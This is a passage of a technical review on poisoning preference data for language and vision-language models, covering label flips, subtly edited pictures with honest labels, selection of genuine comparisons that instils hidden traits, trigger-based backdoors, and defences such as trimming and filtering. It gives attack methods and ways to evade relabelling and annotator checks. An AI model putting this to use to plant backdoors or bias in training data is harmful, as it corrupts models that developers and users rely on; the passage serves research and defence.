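This is possible because, when the features are fixed, the labels affect the fit only through the label-weighted sum of the feature differences. For example, flipping ten comparisons in which the chosen answer is 0.2 higher on a length feature has the same effect as flipping two in which it is 1 higher, because the differences total 2 in both cases, provided that the pairs differ in nothing else. Two flips with exactly opposite feature differences cancel, so the attacker can drop both.

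Let xᵢ be the feature difference in comparison i, aᵢ the change that the original attack makes to its label, and zᵢ the change in the cheaper attack. The problem is to

minimise Σ|zᵢ| subject to Σ zᵢxᵢ = Σ aᵢxᵢ.

Choosing which whole labels to flip is the same hard selection problem as before, so Kusaka and colleagues allow fractional changes, as if the attacker could adjust the share of annotators who prefer each output. The attacker can solve the resulting linear program quickly and then round the answer to whole labels.

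With N comparisons and n features, an attacker has N unknowns but only n equations to satisfy. More comparisons per feature therefore give the attacker more substitutes, meaning other sets of flips with the same effect on the model. If the original attack flips labels at random, on average only n/N of the squared length of its changes affects the model. In simulations with random data, substitutes with fewer flips appeared once there were roughly five comparisons per feature. Adding features makes substitutes harder to find because they must match the original attack on more features. Kusaka and colleagues prove that if one model's features can express everything another's can, reaching the same target takes at least as many flips in the richer model.

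They also prove a lower bound on the cost. Let u be the part of the original changes that affects the model. Any cheaper attack must have the same effective part, so Σzᵢuᵢ equals the squared length of u. That sum cannot exceed Σ|zᵢ| times the largest entry of u, which gives

cost ≥ ‖u‖²/max|uᵢ|.

In the simulations the cheapest attack cost up to about three or four times this minimum.

The researchers then tried the method on an attack that flips 5% of labels to make a language model's answers longer. They trained the models with DPO and measured how much longer the answers were than those of a model trained on clean labels.

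| Dataset and model | Comparisons per feature | Flips saved | Extra length, original attack | Extra length, cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 14 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 18 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 31 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 39 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
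| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |

The savings rise steadily with the number of comparisons per feature, as the theory predicts. On a third dataset, with about 3,000 training comparisons and at least 3,072 features, the method saved nothing.

Larger datasets required more label flips, but a smaller fraction of their labels. With Phi-3.5-mini, the attack that needed fewer flips changed about 5,600 labels in HH-RLHF (3.5% of the total) and 3,200 in the smaller PKU-SafeRLHF (4.3%).

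On HH-RLHF, some of the attacks that used fewer flips also lengthened answers less. With Phi-3.5-mini, the reduced attack lost half its effect. Rounding may be part of the reason, because the solution to the linear program can contain as many fractional labels as there are features. This model has 3,072 features, and the original attack flipped only about 8,000 labels. The theory also assumes fixed features, but DPO trained the whole model, so the features changed during training. If the model could adapt its features freely, an attack with far fewer flips might in principle work. Kusaka and colleagues consider that case too pessimistic, because training would probably not find the required features.

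### Removing the comparisons that could matter most

Yang, Xu and Lai used their constant gradient shift result to build a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026). The defence gives each comparison an impact score of β‖v‖, the size of the gradient shift that flipping its label would cause. A flip does not change the length of v, so the developer can calculate the scores correctly from corrupted data. The developer also has to supply K, an upper limit on the number of flips.

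Trim-K deletes the K comparisons with the highest scores and trains on the rest. It never asks whether a label looks wrong, whereas trimmed likelihood discards the labels that seem least probable. Soft-Trim-K keeps every comparison but gives the one ranked r a weight of

exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ)

if r is K or less, and a weight of 1 otherwise. With K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, the comparison with the highest score gets a weight of 0.09, and the weights rise gradually to almost 1 at the cutoff.

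Yang and colleagues compare training on the defended data with ordinary DPO on the full, clean dataset, and split the difference between the two gradients into two errors. One is the cost on clean data: the developer loses honest comparisons, which changes the result even without an attack. The other is the surviving attack, from flips that the defence did not remove. If the highest remaining score is s, and the loss is an average over comparisons, then for Trim-K

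- the cost on clean data is at most (Ks + the sum of the K highest scores)/N
- the surviving attack is at most Ks/(N − K).

Suppose 100 of 10,000 comparisons have scores of 0.2, the rest have scores of at most 0.05, and K is 100. Without a defence, an attacker can shift the average gradient by up to 0.0020. After trimming, the attack that remains can shift it by only 0.0005, but trimming clean data may itself shift it by as much as 0.0025.

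The combined limit of 0.0030 is worse than the limit with no defence. This is true in general, because the limit on the harm from trimming clean data already includes the K highest scores, which are all that an attacker could exploit in the first place. The formulas therefore cannot show that trimming is worthwhile. Trimming helps when the deleted comparisons provide much the same information as the remaining ones, so that the actual harm on clean data is far below its limit. Yang and colleagues say that their limits do not rank the methods, and they use experiments to do so.

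### How the defence performed

The main experiment used 160,000 comparisons from SHP, a log-linear policy with 384 features, and attacks that flipped 30% of the labels. Yang and colleagues present the 30% rate as a severe stress test, not as a realistic rate. The targeted attack was designed to move the policy as far from the reference as clean training would, but in the opposite direction. The table shows the KL divergence from the policy that DPO learned on clean data, where lower is better. It measures how far the attack moved the policy, not the quality of the policy's answers. "Penalty" means training also penalised distance from the reference weights.

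| Method | Random flips | Flips on highest-impact comparisons | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Robust DPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trim-K did very well when the attacker flipped exactly the comparisons that it removes. The remaining divergence of 0.018 matched the divergence after the researchers trimmed 48,000 comparisons from clean data, so all of it came from lost information. Against the targeted attack, Trim-K alone did worse than no defence. It deleted only 42% of the flipped comparisons, and 58% of the comparisons it deleted were honest.

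The penalty provided most of the protection against the targeted attack. By itself it cut the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130, and trimming reduced it by a further 9%. But the penalty caused a divergence of 0.069 even with clean data. Two existing methods designed for changes in the population of raters did slightly better than the best trimming method, with divergences of 0.103 and 0.107, but they also moved the policy by about 0.09 when there was no attack.

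Robust DPO was by far the best method against random flips and the worst against the targeted attack, as expected, since it gives extra weight to labels that contradict the model.

Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on smaller samples from SHP, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, with 6,000 training comparisons each. They measured divergence over only two answers per prompt, so these figures are not comparable with those above.

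| Dataset | Labels flipped | DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty | Soft-Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| SHP | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 | 0.041 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 | 0.072 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
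| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 | 0.031 |

With 30% of labels flipped, both trimming methods with a penalty beat undefended DPO on every dataset, although they barely improved on the penalty alone. With 5% flipped, the penalty moved the policy further than the attack did, so a developer who expects few false labels may do better with ordinary DPO. The 5% budget was too small for the attacker to reach such a distant target. The best flips the search found left a gradient about 70% as long as the one they had to cancel, compared with 10% to 17% at the largest budget.

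### What the developer has to know

The guarantee holds only if K is at least the true number of flips, which, like ε, the developer may be unable to determine from the data. In another test, the attacker flipped 20% of labels while the developer's assumed share ranged from 0% to 32%. Trimming with a penalty beat undefended DPO at every setting, but trimming without one generally did more harm as K rose. The researchers also chose K by checking which value kept the policy closest to one trained on clean data, a comparison that a developer under attack could not make. Even with this comparison, the chosen K was below the true number of flips in 21 of 36 cases.

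The proofs cover log-linear policies whose weights stay within a limited distance of the reference during training, and nobody has proved a similar guarantee for a full language model. In a neural network, the impact scores change as the policy learns, so a ranking made before training can go out of date. Yang and colleagues ran a preliminary test on a very small network with eight hidden units and frozen text features. With 30% of labels flipped, the divergence was 0.213 for DPO, 0.141 with a penalty, and 0.115 with both a penalty and Trim-K. Recalculating the scores every 500 steps lowered the last figure to 0.106.

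The defence also relies on the attacker not changing the outputs. An attacker who can rewrite them can change the impact scores. For example, the attacker could make the outputs in a corrupted pair so similar that the pair ranks below the cutoff, or make honest pairs look extreme so that the developer deletes them.

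## Altered outputs with honest labels

A developer can in principle find a false label by asking people to judge the comparison again. This doesn't work if the attacker edits the outputs that raters compare and doesn't change their labels. Edited outputs can also teach a model things that no set of flipped labels could.

### What an edit can add

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 comparisons between A, which answers the user's question, and B, which doesn't. Raters chose A 880 times. The learner uses two features of each output: whether it answers the question and whether it compliments the reader. None of the outputs contains a compliment, so the feature difference in every comparison is (1, 0).

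A flip only turns (1, 0) into (−1, 0), so no set of flips can change the policy's weight on compliments.

Now suppose the attacker changes no labels but adds a compliment to A in 50 comparisons, 49 of which A won. In the other 950 comparisons, A won 831 to 119, so the reward model adds ln(831/119), or 1.94, to a response's score for answering the question. In the edited comparisons, the score gap is ln(49/1), or 3.89. Only the compliment distinguishes the two groups, so the model attributes the remaining 1.95 to the compliment. Editing 5% of the records therefore makes a compliment raise the score about as much as answering the question does.

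The attacker has to choose the comparisons carefully. In 50 random comparisons, A would have won about 44, the same 88% as everywhere else, so a fully fitted reward model would have assigned no extra reward to the compliment. An attacker who must submit outputs before raters see them can pair the edited output with an obviously poor one, so that nearly every rater picks the edited one.

Methods that discard or down-weight improbable labels do not help here. The fitted model assigns a probability of 98% to the winning label of an edited pair, so trimmed likelihood would discard honest votes for B first. Mandal and colleagues note that their trimming procedure works on its own only when the corruption is limited to labels, so they filter on features before trimming.

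### Correct answers that teach a mistake

Pictures are a convenient target because small changes to them are hard to see. *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) describes an attack on vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. Each comparison contains a picture, a question and two answers. The attacker contributes new comparisons to a developer's DPO dataset and alters only their pictures, which are part of the input that both answers share.

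In one task, each poisoned comparison contains an image of a green traffic light and a question about the light's colour. The label ranks "green" above "red", and any annotator would agree. But after training, the model calls red lights green in unaltered photographs. In the other two tasks, the model learns to call red cars blue and to identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden.

This is possible because the picture affects which way a comparison pushes the model's weights. A faint change to the picture can alter that direction while the words and the label stay the same. Jian and Yang choose changes that make a correctly labeled comparison about green lights also push the model toward the wrong answer for red ones. They change no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacker needs the model's initial weights, which are public for open-weight models, but cannot change the developer's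 existing data.

The clean dataset had 12,283 comparisons, so a 2% budget meant adding about 246. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-2B, the model that Jian and Yang studied most closely. Success is the percentage of unaltered test pictures for which the model gave the attacker's answer. The "false labels" attack, included for comparison, used unaltered pictures of the target, such as red lights, and labeled the wrong answer as preferred.

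| Task | Budget | Success, clean training | Success, altered pictures | Success, false labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump identified as Biden | 2% | 0.0 | 79.8 | 83.8 |
| Red car called blue | 5% | 0.5 | 66.5 | 64.0 |
| Red light called green | 2% | 1.0 | 98.0 | 98.5 |

Keeping the labels honest therefore cost the attacker very little. Random changes to the pictures, within the same limit, achieved at most 2.5%.

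The poisoning barely reduced ordinary performance. In the traffic-light task, the model's scores on two general tests of visual question answering changed by less than one point. Its accuracy on green lights was 97.2%, compared with 90.2% after clean training, probably because the poisoned comparisons also trained it to answer correctly about green lights. A developer who tested the model on red lights would notice the problem immediately, but would need a reason to run that test.

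Jian and Yang also attacked Qwen3-VL-8B and two InternVL3.5 models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The smaller Qwen model was easier to attack on traffic lights and the larger one on cars, so larger models were not reliably safer. In another task, the attacker tried to make the model present junk food as healthy. With a 2% budget, the attack succeeded on 97.0% of test pictures for Qwen3-VL-2B, 87.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 48.5% for InternVL3.5-8B. With a 5% budget, the figures were 97.5%, 98.0% and 73.5%.

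The attack is much weaker when the attacker makes the pictures for a different model from the one being trained. Jian and Yang trained the other three models on pictures they had made for Qwen3-VL-2B. The attack's success rate on the three main tasks ranged from 12.5% to 59.0%, compared with at most 0.5% when they trained on the same comparisons with unaltered pictures.

Simple defences gave uneven protection. Compressing the poisoned pictures as JPEG files before training kept the attack's success rate low on the car task, but the other two attacks still worked with larger budgets. Random cropping and resizing also tended to raise the number of poisoned comparisons an attack needed, though the Trump attack still reached about 90% success with a 3% budget. Filters that look for unusual pictures did little better than chance, and the best one caught only 12.9% of the poisoned pictures when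 it flagged the most suspicious 10% of all pictures. These filters used features from a general-purpose image model, so a filter based on how each comparison affects the model in training might do better.

Jian and Yang acknowledge that their theory assumes plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually train with more complex optimizers such as AdamW. They tested only standard DPO and suggest trying other variants and more preference datasets.

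### Why the labels pass inspection

In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) study an attack on text-to-image models that alters the outputs. The attacker submits pairs of pictures for other people to judge. One picture suits the prompt and the other is visibly worse, so annotators honestly choose the first. But the attacker has subtly altered the first picture so that the reward model's image encoder represents it as containing something it doesn't show, such as a strawberry in a picture of other fruit.

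The researchers tried this with six goals and two types of reward model, poisoning 2% of the data. The reward models scored pictures with the attacker's chosen content higher in 8% to 56% of test pairs before the attack and in 88% to 100% after it. The attack is meant to work only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger.

Labelling companies often check annotators by mixing in questions with known answers and giving each person a trust score. Duan and colleagues point out that these checks cannot catch their altered pictures, because the annotators are answering correctly. They also acknowledge that they assume an attacker can get pictures into the labelling process, and that they did not test whether an AI judge would prefer the altered pictures.

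Relabelling a random sample fails for the same reason. Suppose two honest raters disagree on 25% of comparisons, and an attacker flips 2% of the labels at random. A new rater will disagree with about 75% of the flipped labels, which raises the overall disagreement rate from 25% to 26%. In a sample of 500, chance alone moves this rate by about two points, so the developer would probably miss the attack. A sample of 20,000 would probably reveal it. But if the attacker had altered the outputs and left the labels honest, even relabelling the whole dataset would show no increase.

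Discarding comparisons that raters disagree on can even help the attacker. If 2% of the comparisons are poisoned and nearly all raters agree on them, a developer who discards the quarter of honest comparisons that raters dispute raises the poisoned share to about 2.6%.

### Choosing among genuine comparisons

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) show in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* that choosing which genuine comparisons to keep can give a model a new behaviour, so an attacker may not need to alter any of them. They used another model to estimate how well each comparison agreed with the behaviour they wanted, and trained on those that agreed most. In one case, the selected comparisons contained no Spanish, but the trained model answered in Spanish. Other selections gave models a fondness for a particular animal or the persona of an evil ruler.

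Syla and Li (2026) explain in lecture notes on this work that the researchers removed examples openly related to the behaviour. Each remaining comparison was only faintly related to the behaviour, but these faint connections added up. The selections also influenced models other than the one that made them.

An idealised calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 740,000 comparisons differ along some behaviour's direction by random amounts that average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01. In a random sample of 25,000, these amounts mostly cancel and total about 1.6 in one direction or the other. The 25,000 comparisons with the highest amounts average 0.022 each, for a total of about 555. Nobody reading one of these comparisons would notice anything, but at the start of training, together they push the model as hard as 555 comparisons that each differ by a full point.

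Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, made selections of this size from Tulu 2.5, a real preference dataset with about 740,000 candidate comparisons. One selection targeted sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and another targeted general misalignment, including a wish to harm people. They trained five models with DPO on each selection. This increased the targeted trait compared with both the original models and models trained on random samples.

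This attacker discards about 97% of the data, far more than the usual limit on ε allows. A publisher who releases a "curated" subset could do this, but an annotator could not. Deletions small enough to go unnoticed have much less effect. If the attacker in the calculation above deleted only the 1% of comparisons that most opposed the behaviour, the average push per remaining comparison would be about eighty times weaker than in the selected 25,000.

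The way developers select training data can change a model's behaviour even without an attacker. *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* (2026) compares methods that choose training examples for efficiency. Models trained on different selections were equally accurate on their tasks but differed in refusal rate, answer length and truthfulness. The study used example answers rather than comparisons, but developers filter preference data too.

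Reading the data is a weak safeguard. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) asked machine learning researchers to predict what behaviour each of 64 datasets would cause. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and a leading language model was right 86% of the time. These datasets, too, contained example answers, and Ye and colleagues had built many of them so that their effects would be hard to predict.

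Hu and colleagues take a more promising approach by examining the dataset as a whole. Their method, SALVE, searches for a written instruction that would make an untrained model's preferences match those in the dataset. A second model then uses the instruction to predict how training would change behaviour. For almost every model they tested, at least one of three searches produced an instruction that pointed clearly to the hidden trait. Random samples almost always produced generic instructions, so false alarms should be rare. But they tested only datasets they had built to have a hidden effect, and they warn that a single instruction may capture only the most prominent effect.

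### Text and robot trajectories

The image attacks do not transfer easily to text, because an attacker cannot change a word as imperceptibly as a pixel. Someone who edits text has to rely on changes that readers see but think harmless, such as a compliment or a brand name. The selection experiments are better evidence of a risk to language models because they used ordinary, unaltered text.

Robot trajectories are more like pictures, since they consist of continuous measurements such as joint angles and speeds. They also have their own weakness, which is that a rater may judge a video while the learner trains on the recorded measurements. Someone who altered the measurements but not the video could change what the robot learns even if every rater judged honestly. The theory of Mandal and colleagues covers such an attacker, but only for linear models. Developers who work in a simulator could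 check for this tampering by replaying the recorded actions and comparing the result with the video the rater saw.

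## Poisoned pairs that change answers to ordinary prompts

In experiments since 2023, researchers have used small shares of corrupted preference pairs to make language models write longer answers, praise a company or repeat one chosen reply. Any altered text is visible in the data, but few people will read all of a file with 300,000 comparisons.

### Longer answers from flipped labels

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who sees the whole preference dataset and can reverse 5% of its labels. The attacker wants the model to give longer answers, which cost more when a provider charges by the token. The dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, had about 330,000 comparisons, each labelled with which of two answers was less harmful. They trained a reward model on these labels, then trained LLaMA-7B against it with PPO.

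Their attack, RankPoison, flips the labels of pairs in which the rejected answer is much longer than the chosen one, but avoids pairs whose answers differ a lot in safety. The researchers compared it with flipping the same number of labels, picked at random from pairs whose rejected answer was longer.

| Labels | Test pairs where the reward model scored the longer answer higher | Average answer length, in tokens | Harmful answers |
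|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.5% | 63.1 | 7.4% |
| Random flips toward length | 46.1% | 73.5 | 13.7% |
| RankPoison | 50.2% | 85.6 | 9.9% |

RankPoison made answers 36% longer and raised the share of harmful answers by a third. Wang and colleagues still describe the model's safety as well preserved, and its average score from a clean reward model rose slightly. When the attack ignored differences in safety, answers grew to 116 tokens and 16.7% of them were harmful, so the attacker had to give up more than half of the extra length to stay inconspicuous.

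Ordinary quality checks would probably have missed the attack. GPT-4 rated the poisoned model's answers as more helpful than the clean model's on 17.8% of questions, less helpful on 11.6%, and equally helpful on the rest.

The attack also worked on a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model and on the HH-RLHF dataset, where answers grew from 42 to 55 tokens with no increase in harmful answers. It had little effect on OPT-6.7B, whose answers were longer than the clean model's on only half of the prompts. With a different goal, the same amount of label flipping raised the frequency of exclamation marks in answers from 1.7% to 76.3%.

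Flipping 1% of the comparisons was not enough to lengthen answers; the attack needed about 3%. As a defence, the researchers deleted the 5% of comparisons with the highest training loss. This removed about two fifths of the extra length but raised the share of harmful answers to 12.0%, probably because the deleted comparisons included unflipped ones that had trained the model to be safe.

### One reply promoted by about ninety flips

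A narrower goal can take far fewer flips. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to make a reward model score one chosen answer above or below all others. They made the task hard by promoting the answer that a clean reward model scored lowest and demoting the one it scored highest. They measured success as the share of other answers that scored below the promoted answer or above the demoted one.

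They trained a LLaMA-7B reward model on a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with 30,000 comparisons. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, about 90, gave a 100% success rate for both goals and barely reduced the reward model's accuracy on test data.

This result comes from a single run on a dataset that made the attack easy. The same answers appear in many of its comparisons, so the attacker could find many pairs that included the target or something very similar. As with the houseplants, a few flipped preferences may make up a large share of the evidence about one answer.

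Similar attacks were often much weaker in other settings. On simulated robots, flipping 10% of the labels to promote a trajectory succeeded about 90% of the time in one environment and just over 50% in two others. On Atari games, the best attacks succeeded nearly 50% of the time with 5% of labels flipped. On Amazon product ratings, the attack succeeded completely against a neural reward model with 5% of labels flipped, but needed 10% against a linear one.

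Wu and colleagues tested several defences. One removes statistical outliers, another removes the labels with the highest loss, and a third, called ALIBI, adds privacy noise to the labels and then estimates the true ones. None noticeably weakened the attack on the language reward model. ALIBI did better on the Amazon data. When 10% of the labels were flipped, it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to about 60% for promotion and 40% for demotion.

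The researchers note that only 70 annotators labelled the full safety dataset, so four dishonest ones could corrupt nearly 6% of it. They recommend using more annotators and taking a majority vote on each pair. Voting helps most when honest annotators agree. Suppose three annotators judge each pair, and an honest one picks the better answer 95% of the time. The majority is wrong on 0.7% of pairs if all three are honest, and on 10% if one always votes for the worse answer. If honest annotators pick the better answer only 75% of the time, one dishonest vote raises the error rate from 16% to 44%.

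### A company's name in nearly every answer

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) injected new comparisons to try to make a model mention a chosen company or group in a positive or negative tone, whatever the user had asked. They used six targets, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees. Another language model wrote the poisoned answers by working the target into answers that people had preferred.

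| Dataset | Clean comparisons | Injected comparisons | Ratio of injected to clean | Ratio in the fine-tuning examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 348,718 | 3,500 | 1.0% | 5.1% |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness part | 43,835 | 2,000 | 4.6% | 2.3% |

The last column matters because the researchers also poisoned supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers, so their results do not show the effect of poisoned comparisons alone.

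The poisoned reward models were as accurate on clean test pairs as the unpoisoned ones, at about 72%. But in 88% of HH-RLHF test pairs, they scored a reply that mentioned the target in the wanted tone above the reply people had preferred. The figure was 22% for reward models trained on clean data. On SHP, poisoning raised it from 65% to 90%.

Baumgärtner and colleagues then trained an 11-billion-parameter model using best-of-N. The model writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the model trains on the highest-scoring answer. They did this three times. The table gives the percentage of replies that mentioned the target in the wanted tone, averaged over the six targets.

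| Dataset and tone | After fine-tuning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, positive | 9.6 | 56.7 | 95.2 | 99.8 |
| HH-RLHF, negative | 1.3 | 4.5 | 15.8 | 32.8 |
| SHP, positive | 19.3 | 63.9 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| SHP, negative | 6.3 | 11.2 | 11.9 | 13.5 |

The results behind these averages varied widely between targets. After the third round, the model trained on HH-RLHF praised Coca-Cola in 99.9% of its replies, while the one trained on SHP did so in only 6.1%. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the rate kept rising and reached at least 10%, which happened in 18 of the 24 cases.

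The strongest attacks would also be the easiest to catch. A few minutes of testing would reveal a model that praises an oil company while answering a question about baking. The researchers suggest that an attacker could limit the mentions to certain prompts, but they did not try this.

### From data to reward model to policy

These reward models changed far more than RankPoison's did, although the doses were similar or smaller. Much of the difference may come from how many honest comparisons involve each feature. Two answers nearly always differ in length, so flips that favour long answers have to outweigh thousands of honest labels. Brand names are much rarer. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*, counted mentions of Tesla in the 160,800 training comparisons of HH-RLHF and found only 56 in chosen answers and 53 in rejected ones. If an attacker makes Tesla part of the preferred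 answer in 3% of the comparisons, the data will contain about 4,800 poisoned examples that mention Tesla and roughly a hundred honest ones.

The reward models also learned the simplest pattern that fitted the poisoned pairs. In one test, Baumgärtner and colleagues left out the pairs that contrasted a positive mention of the target with a negative one. The reward model then rewarded the name itself, and nearly always scored a reply that mentioned the target in the wrong tone above the reply that people had preferred. Even with the contrasting pairs included, when the researchers replaced each target with a similar one, such as Pepsi for Coca-Cola, the reward model still favoured the poisoned reply in 64% of pairs on HH-RLHF and 75% on SHP.

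Best-of-N training can greatly amplify a behaviour, but only if the model already shows it sometimes. If 5% of a model's answers praise a brand, 81% of prompts will have at least one such answer among 32 samples, and a reward model that always prefers such answers will select one for the next round's training data. If only 0.1% of answers praise the brand, the figure falls to 3%. In the experiments, the attack succeeded whenever the fine-tuned model produced the mention the attacker wanted more than 5.3% of the time, although it sometimes succeeded when that rate was lower. With one exception, it succeeded only when the reward model scored the poisoned reply above the preferred one in at least 82.8% of pairs.

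A developer can break this loop by using separate data for the two stages. Baumgärtner and colleagues had a clean reward model choose among the poisoned model's answers. In the early rounds, it picked few answers that mentioned the target, and it picked them often only after most of the answers mentioned it. The researchers did not retrain the poisoned model on those choices, but the test suggests that an attacker who can poison only the fine-tuning examples would gain much less from the later rounds.

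With PPO, a stronger bias in the reward model does not always produce a stronger bias in the policy. Wang and colleagues trained RankPoison's reward model for one, two or three passes through the data. The reward model trained for one pass favoured long answers most, but the policy trained against it gave the shortest answers. More PPO training made answers longer. Wu and colleagues also trained a policy with RLHF on their flipped labels. Without an attack, the policy gave the target answer less than 1% of the time. It gave that answer 93% of the time when 1% of labels were flipped, and 99% of the time when 5% were flipped. The effect on the policy was slightly weaker than the effect on the reward model, which was complete with 0.3% of labels flipped, but the two tests used different target answers.

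### Dose and model size

PoisonBench is the broadest comparison of how different models respond to poisoned preferences. Fu and colleagues used DPO to train 22 open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. In four of the eight scenarios, they poisoned 3% of HH-RLHF so that preferred answers mentioned Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. In the other four, they poisoned 5% of UltraFeedback to make answers less helpful, truthful, honest or faithful to instructions.

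PoisonBench also put a trigger in its poisoned prompts and measured success on test prompts that included it. Its results are therefore less informative about ordinary prompts than about how the amount of poisoned pairs and the size of the model affect what the model learns from them.

On prompts without the trigger, the rate of the target behaviour usually changed by less than two percentage points, but it sometimes rose much more. After poisoned training, Llama-2-13B mentioned Starbucks in about 25% of its answers when the trigger was present and about 16% when it was absent, compared with 3 of 8,552 answers after clean training. An attacker who wants the behaviour to appear only with the trigger may therefore also cause it on ordinary prompts.

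The average rate of inserted mentions ranged from 0.7% for Yi-1.5-9B to 82% for Qwen1.5-14B. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less so in others. The rate fell from 67% to 12% between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, but rose from 37% to 82% between the 4- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen1.5. Fu and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen2.5, which allows a more detailed comparison. The table covers the first five.

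| Qwen2.5 size | Average rate of inserted mentions | Helpfulness lost, in points | Share of clean helpfulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 8.0% | 35.7 | 78% |
| 1.5B | 29.2% | 43.3 | 75% |
| 3B | 15.7% | 48.4 | 80% |
| 7B | 31.0% | 49.6 | 78% |
| 14B | 78.3% | 53.1 | 82% |

At 32 billion parameters, the rate of inserted mentions fell back to 54%. The loss of helpfulness hardly changes with model size as a share of the clean score. The absolute loss appears to grow steadily, but mostly because better models start from higher scores. For truthfulness, the relative loss did vary, from 4% in the smallest model to 26% in the 14-billion-parameter model. A model may need to be fairly truthful before poisoned data can make it less truthful.

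To study dose, Fu and colleagues varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a formula to the results. For mentions of Tesla by Qwen1.5-14B, it was

ln f = 153.99r − 7.36,

where f is the share of answers with a mention and r is the poisoned share of the data. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model's behaviour. However, the formula points the other way for small doses. Poisoning 0.1% of the data raises f by only about a sixth, from 0.064% to 0.074%, and poisoning 1% raises it to 0.3%.

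The formula also fails at higher doses. At 3% poison, it gives a Tesla mention rate of 6.5%, but the rate in the main experiment was about 65%. At 5% poison, it gives an impossible 140%. The corresponding formula for Phi-2, a more resistant model, works better at 3% poison, giving 1.2% against a measured rate of about 1.3%. The real curve probably starts almost flat, rises steeply and then levels off, with the steep part at a different dose for each model. This would fit RankPoison's failure at 1% and success at 3%. It also means that a test on one model cannot establish a safe level of poison for another.

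Changing the training loss did not help much. On Llama-2-7B, poison aimed at helpfulness and harmlessness lowered the scores by an average of 30.0 points with DPO, 28.6 with robust DPO and 22.7 with IPO. IPO had the smallest drop but the largest side effect, changing helpfulness on prompts without the trigger by 21 points, compared with 12 for DPO.

A strict data filter worked better. Fu and colleagues used an automatic filter to score each comparison as a training example and kept only the top-scoring 10%. This reduced the loss of helpfulness in Llama-3-8B from 48.0 points to 8.4, though some of the improvement may come from training on much less data. A safety classifier that screened the model's answers made almost no difference, probably because unhelpful answers are rarely unsafe.

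### Preferring a text without writing it

A model can learn to rank poisoned answers above clean ones and still seldom write them. *BenchDoor* (October 2026) reports in an appendix that the models learned this preference but only partly produced the text the attacker wanted.

The DPO loss could cause this because it depends only on how the chosen answer's probability changes relative to the rejected one's. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the score gap between a poisoned answer and a clean one from 0 to 2. The two answers' log-probabilities must then move apart by 20. This can happen in many ways:

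- The poisoned answer gains 20 and the clean one stays the same.
- The poisoned answer stays the same and the clean one loses 20.
- The poisoned answer loses 10 and the clean one loses 30.

The loss and the result of a test of which answer the model ranks higher are the same in all three cases. But in the third case, the model has become about 22,000 times less likely to write the poisoned answer. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may not appear in any comparison.

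The gap between ranking and writing is wider when the model rarely gives the targeted kind of answer to begin with. After clean training, Qwen1.5-14B mentioned Tesla in 2 of 8,552 answers. Even if poisoning made such answers a hundred times as likely, they would be only about 2% of the total.

Supervised fine-tuning has no such gap, because it directly raises the probability of each example answer. Fu and colleagues compared the two stages and found that poisoned fine-tuning examples were much more effective than poisoned comparisons. Poisoning the fine-tuning stage instead raised the average rate of inserted mentions from 4% to 86% for Phi-2, from 43% to 95% for Llama-3-8B, and from 82% to 97% for Qwen1.5-14B. Phi-2 had seemed resistant to poisoned comparisons, but it readily copied the same kind of text after being fine-tuned on examples of it.

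The difference also helps explain why the attack by Baumgärtner and colleagues was so strong. Fine-tuning taught the model to write the poisoned text occasionally, and the reward model then selected for it.

Some training methods, such as SLiC-HF, add a fine-tuning term that directly raises the probability of chosen answers. The term stops good answers from becoming less likely during preference training, but it should do the same for poisoned ones.

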